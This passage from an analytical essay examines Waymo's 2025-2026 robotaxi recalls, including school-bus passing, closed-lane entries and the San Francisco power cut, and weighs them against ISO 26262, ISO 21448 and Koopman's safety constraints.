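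**Hand signals.** Waymo filed the last two recalls on 19 November. One concerns a collision on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The Waymo stopped when an officer told it to, but passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind an obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Unlike the hypothetical robotaxi that drove past a police officer at a green light, this one recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it.

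### Malfunction or functional insufficiency?

The verdict on functional safety depends on whether these events count as malfunctions. None of the recalls involves a broken sensor or a failed chip, but unintended behaviour also counts as a malfunction, and passing school buses was presumably unintended.

The school-bus case is the closest to a malfunction. One software release introduced the behaviour, as a programming error might, and the feature had not caused it before. But a prediction can be wrong even when the code is correct, and the repair changed whether staying stopped for a school bus or getting out of its way had priority. A wrong order of priority is a gap in the specification, which would be a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

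Entering a closed lane is harder to call a malfunction. A car that does not recognize a row of cones has reached the limit of its perception. If it recognizes them but responds to another hazard first, its designers gave it the wrong priorities. Both are functional insufficiencies, and the cones are the triggering condition. Still, a team that specified in its item definition that the car must never enter a closed lane could call every entry a malfunction. The flooded road fits ISO 21448 more clearly, because the car detected the water and slowed down but had no rule that made it stop. The collision at the junction, where the software did not retain the officer's command, also fits it more clearly.

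If the engineers classified driving into a freeway work zone as a malfunction, they would rate its severity, exposure and controllability under ISO 26262. A worker could die (S3), an average freeway driver probably passes a work zone at least once a month (E3), and workers have little time to get out of the way (C3). These ratings add up to 9, so the goal of staying out of work zones would get ASIL C. Under ISO 21448, the engineers would instead have to choose an acceptance criterion, such as no more than one entry per 100,000 work zones, and show that the cars meet it.

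ISO 21448 requires a developer to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios it knows about, including those caused by functional insufficiencies, and Waymo knew about freeway work zones by April. After the June repair, 11 more cars entered closed lanes, so Waymo had not shown that the remaining risk was acceptable. Suspending freeway rides takes freeways out of the operational design domain, which removes the violation for as long as the suspension lasts. Whether Waymo meets the standard on city streets depends partly on what NHTSA finds about school buses.

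### Why the recalls hardly affect the crash rate

Waymo meets the positive risk balance criterion for injuries on city streets, and the recalls barely change this result. The 11 closed-lane entries in the autumn caused no injuries, so they don't add to the count of injury crashes.

Waymo's fleet could still have had a positive risk balance if the events had gone badly. If all 24 entries into freeway work zones and closed lanes in 2026 had ended in an injury crash, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 to 207, and the reduction would have fallen from 82% to about 80%. If all 24 had killed or seriously injured somebody, Waymo would have had 27 such crashes instead of three, and its rate would still be 53% below the human benchmark. This is only a rough illustration, since 11 of the entries came after June and the benchmark excludes freeways.

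Waymo nevertheless fails the American defect test. Twelve citations without a collision were enough for a recall, and by filing it Waymo accepted that its cars had posed an unreasonable risk. The closed-lane defect still has no final remedy, and the school-bus defect may have persisted after the repair. A regulator who looked only at crash rates would have had no reason to act until a worker was hurt.

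### Koopman's eight constraints

| Constraint | Verdict on the public record |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Met for injuries on city streets |
| Defensive driving | Arguable |
| No risk transfer | Met for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole; unknown for road workers and children near school buses |
| Absence of unreasonable risk | Violated, because of the recalls |
| Road rules | Violated at school buses and closed lanes |
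| Non-negligence | Arguable |
| Standards | Unknown without the company's internal evidence |
| Transport system risk | Unknown |

Koopman's definition requires a fleet to meet every constraint, so the two clear violations mean that Waymo's fleet is not acceptably safe. Waymo could dispute the violation of the road-rules constraint, because a literal reading would fail any fleet that ever broke a traffic law. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often they do so before it decided on the recall. But Koopman excuses breaking a rule only where a reasonable driver would have a good reason, and wrongly guessing that the car is blocking the bus is not a good reason.

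A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows why the verdict on defensive driving is arguable. A child ran out from behind a double-parked car near her school, and a Waymo braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Blad reports that Waymo estimates a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that is right, the Waymo reacted much better than a person would have.

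However, a defensive driver might have approached more slowly, since there were other children and a crossing guard nearby. By a rough calculation, a car that braked equally hard over the same distance from about 16 mph would have stopped before reaching her. NHTSA is investigating how the car was supposed to behave near schools. Waymo's comparison is about the car's reaction, so it can be correct even if the car should have slowed down earlier.

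The fleet's non-negligence depends on whether one counts it as one driver. A person who received 12 citations for passing school buses in seven weeks would probably lose their licence. But Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NPR, so they received about one such citation per 1.2 million miles. The true number of violations is presumably higher, since a citation requires a camera or a witness.

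#### The San Francisco power cut

Koopman and Widen's wider idea of loss covers an event that appears in none of these recalls. They had asked what robotaxis would do if an earthquake cut the power to traffic signals. In December 2025, a substation fire left more than 137,000 customers in San Francisco without electricity. Robotaxis froze when the traffic signals went out, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation.

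Waymo's cars are supposed to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop. Many froze instead, and Waymo had too few remote staff to help them all. Robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day. Emergency dispatchers phoned the company 31 times, and one car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

The day's events would barely affect Waymo's injury rate, and functional safety also leaves them out because no part of the cars had to fail. Koopman and Widen would count the delayed ambulance, the dispatchers' extra work and the stranding of so many cars at once as losses.

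### A working safety process or a failing one?

Waymo presents its recalls as evidence that its safety process works, and a spokesperson calls them "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" in Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. The record partly supports this. Waymo's monitoring found the first school-bus event three days before the earliest related citation. Waymo issued the repair outside its normal release schedule, and one update corrected every car, which is impossible with human drivers. After the flooded-road event, the company restricted its service the same day. A company that monitored its cars less closely might well have filed fewer recalls.

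Waymo also called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), a description that is harder to accept after 24 entries in seven months.

Critics mainly object that Waymo's repairs did not last. The DMV pointed out that the November incidents followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). In Austin, the school district complained that Waymo had assured it the school bus problem was fixed while violations continued. Waymo believed its update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, but even if that was true, it would not satisfy a district that wanted no illegal passing at all.

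The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025). That would have kept the cars off the road for more than eight hours each school day, including both rush hours. Waymo would have lost those hours of service, whereas the children bore the risk of continued service. If Waymo's calculation is right that its cars have 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Austin, other people might also have been hurt in the human-driven cars that replaced them.

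The evidence suggests that Waymo finds problems quickly but is less good at checking whether its repairs work. Further incidents of the same kind followed both the school-bus and work-zone repairs. Before a repair is released, someone has to show that it handles variations of the failure as well as the cases that prompted it, which they cannot do with an overall crash rate.

Unlike the school district, which could only ask Waymo to stop, the DMV could order it to. Waymo can return to California's freeways once it has shown the DMV that its cars detect and respond properly to construction zones and emergency vehicles. California now requires evidence of safety in advance for this one kind of driving, while federal regulators mostly look for defects in cars already on the road.
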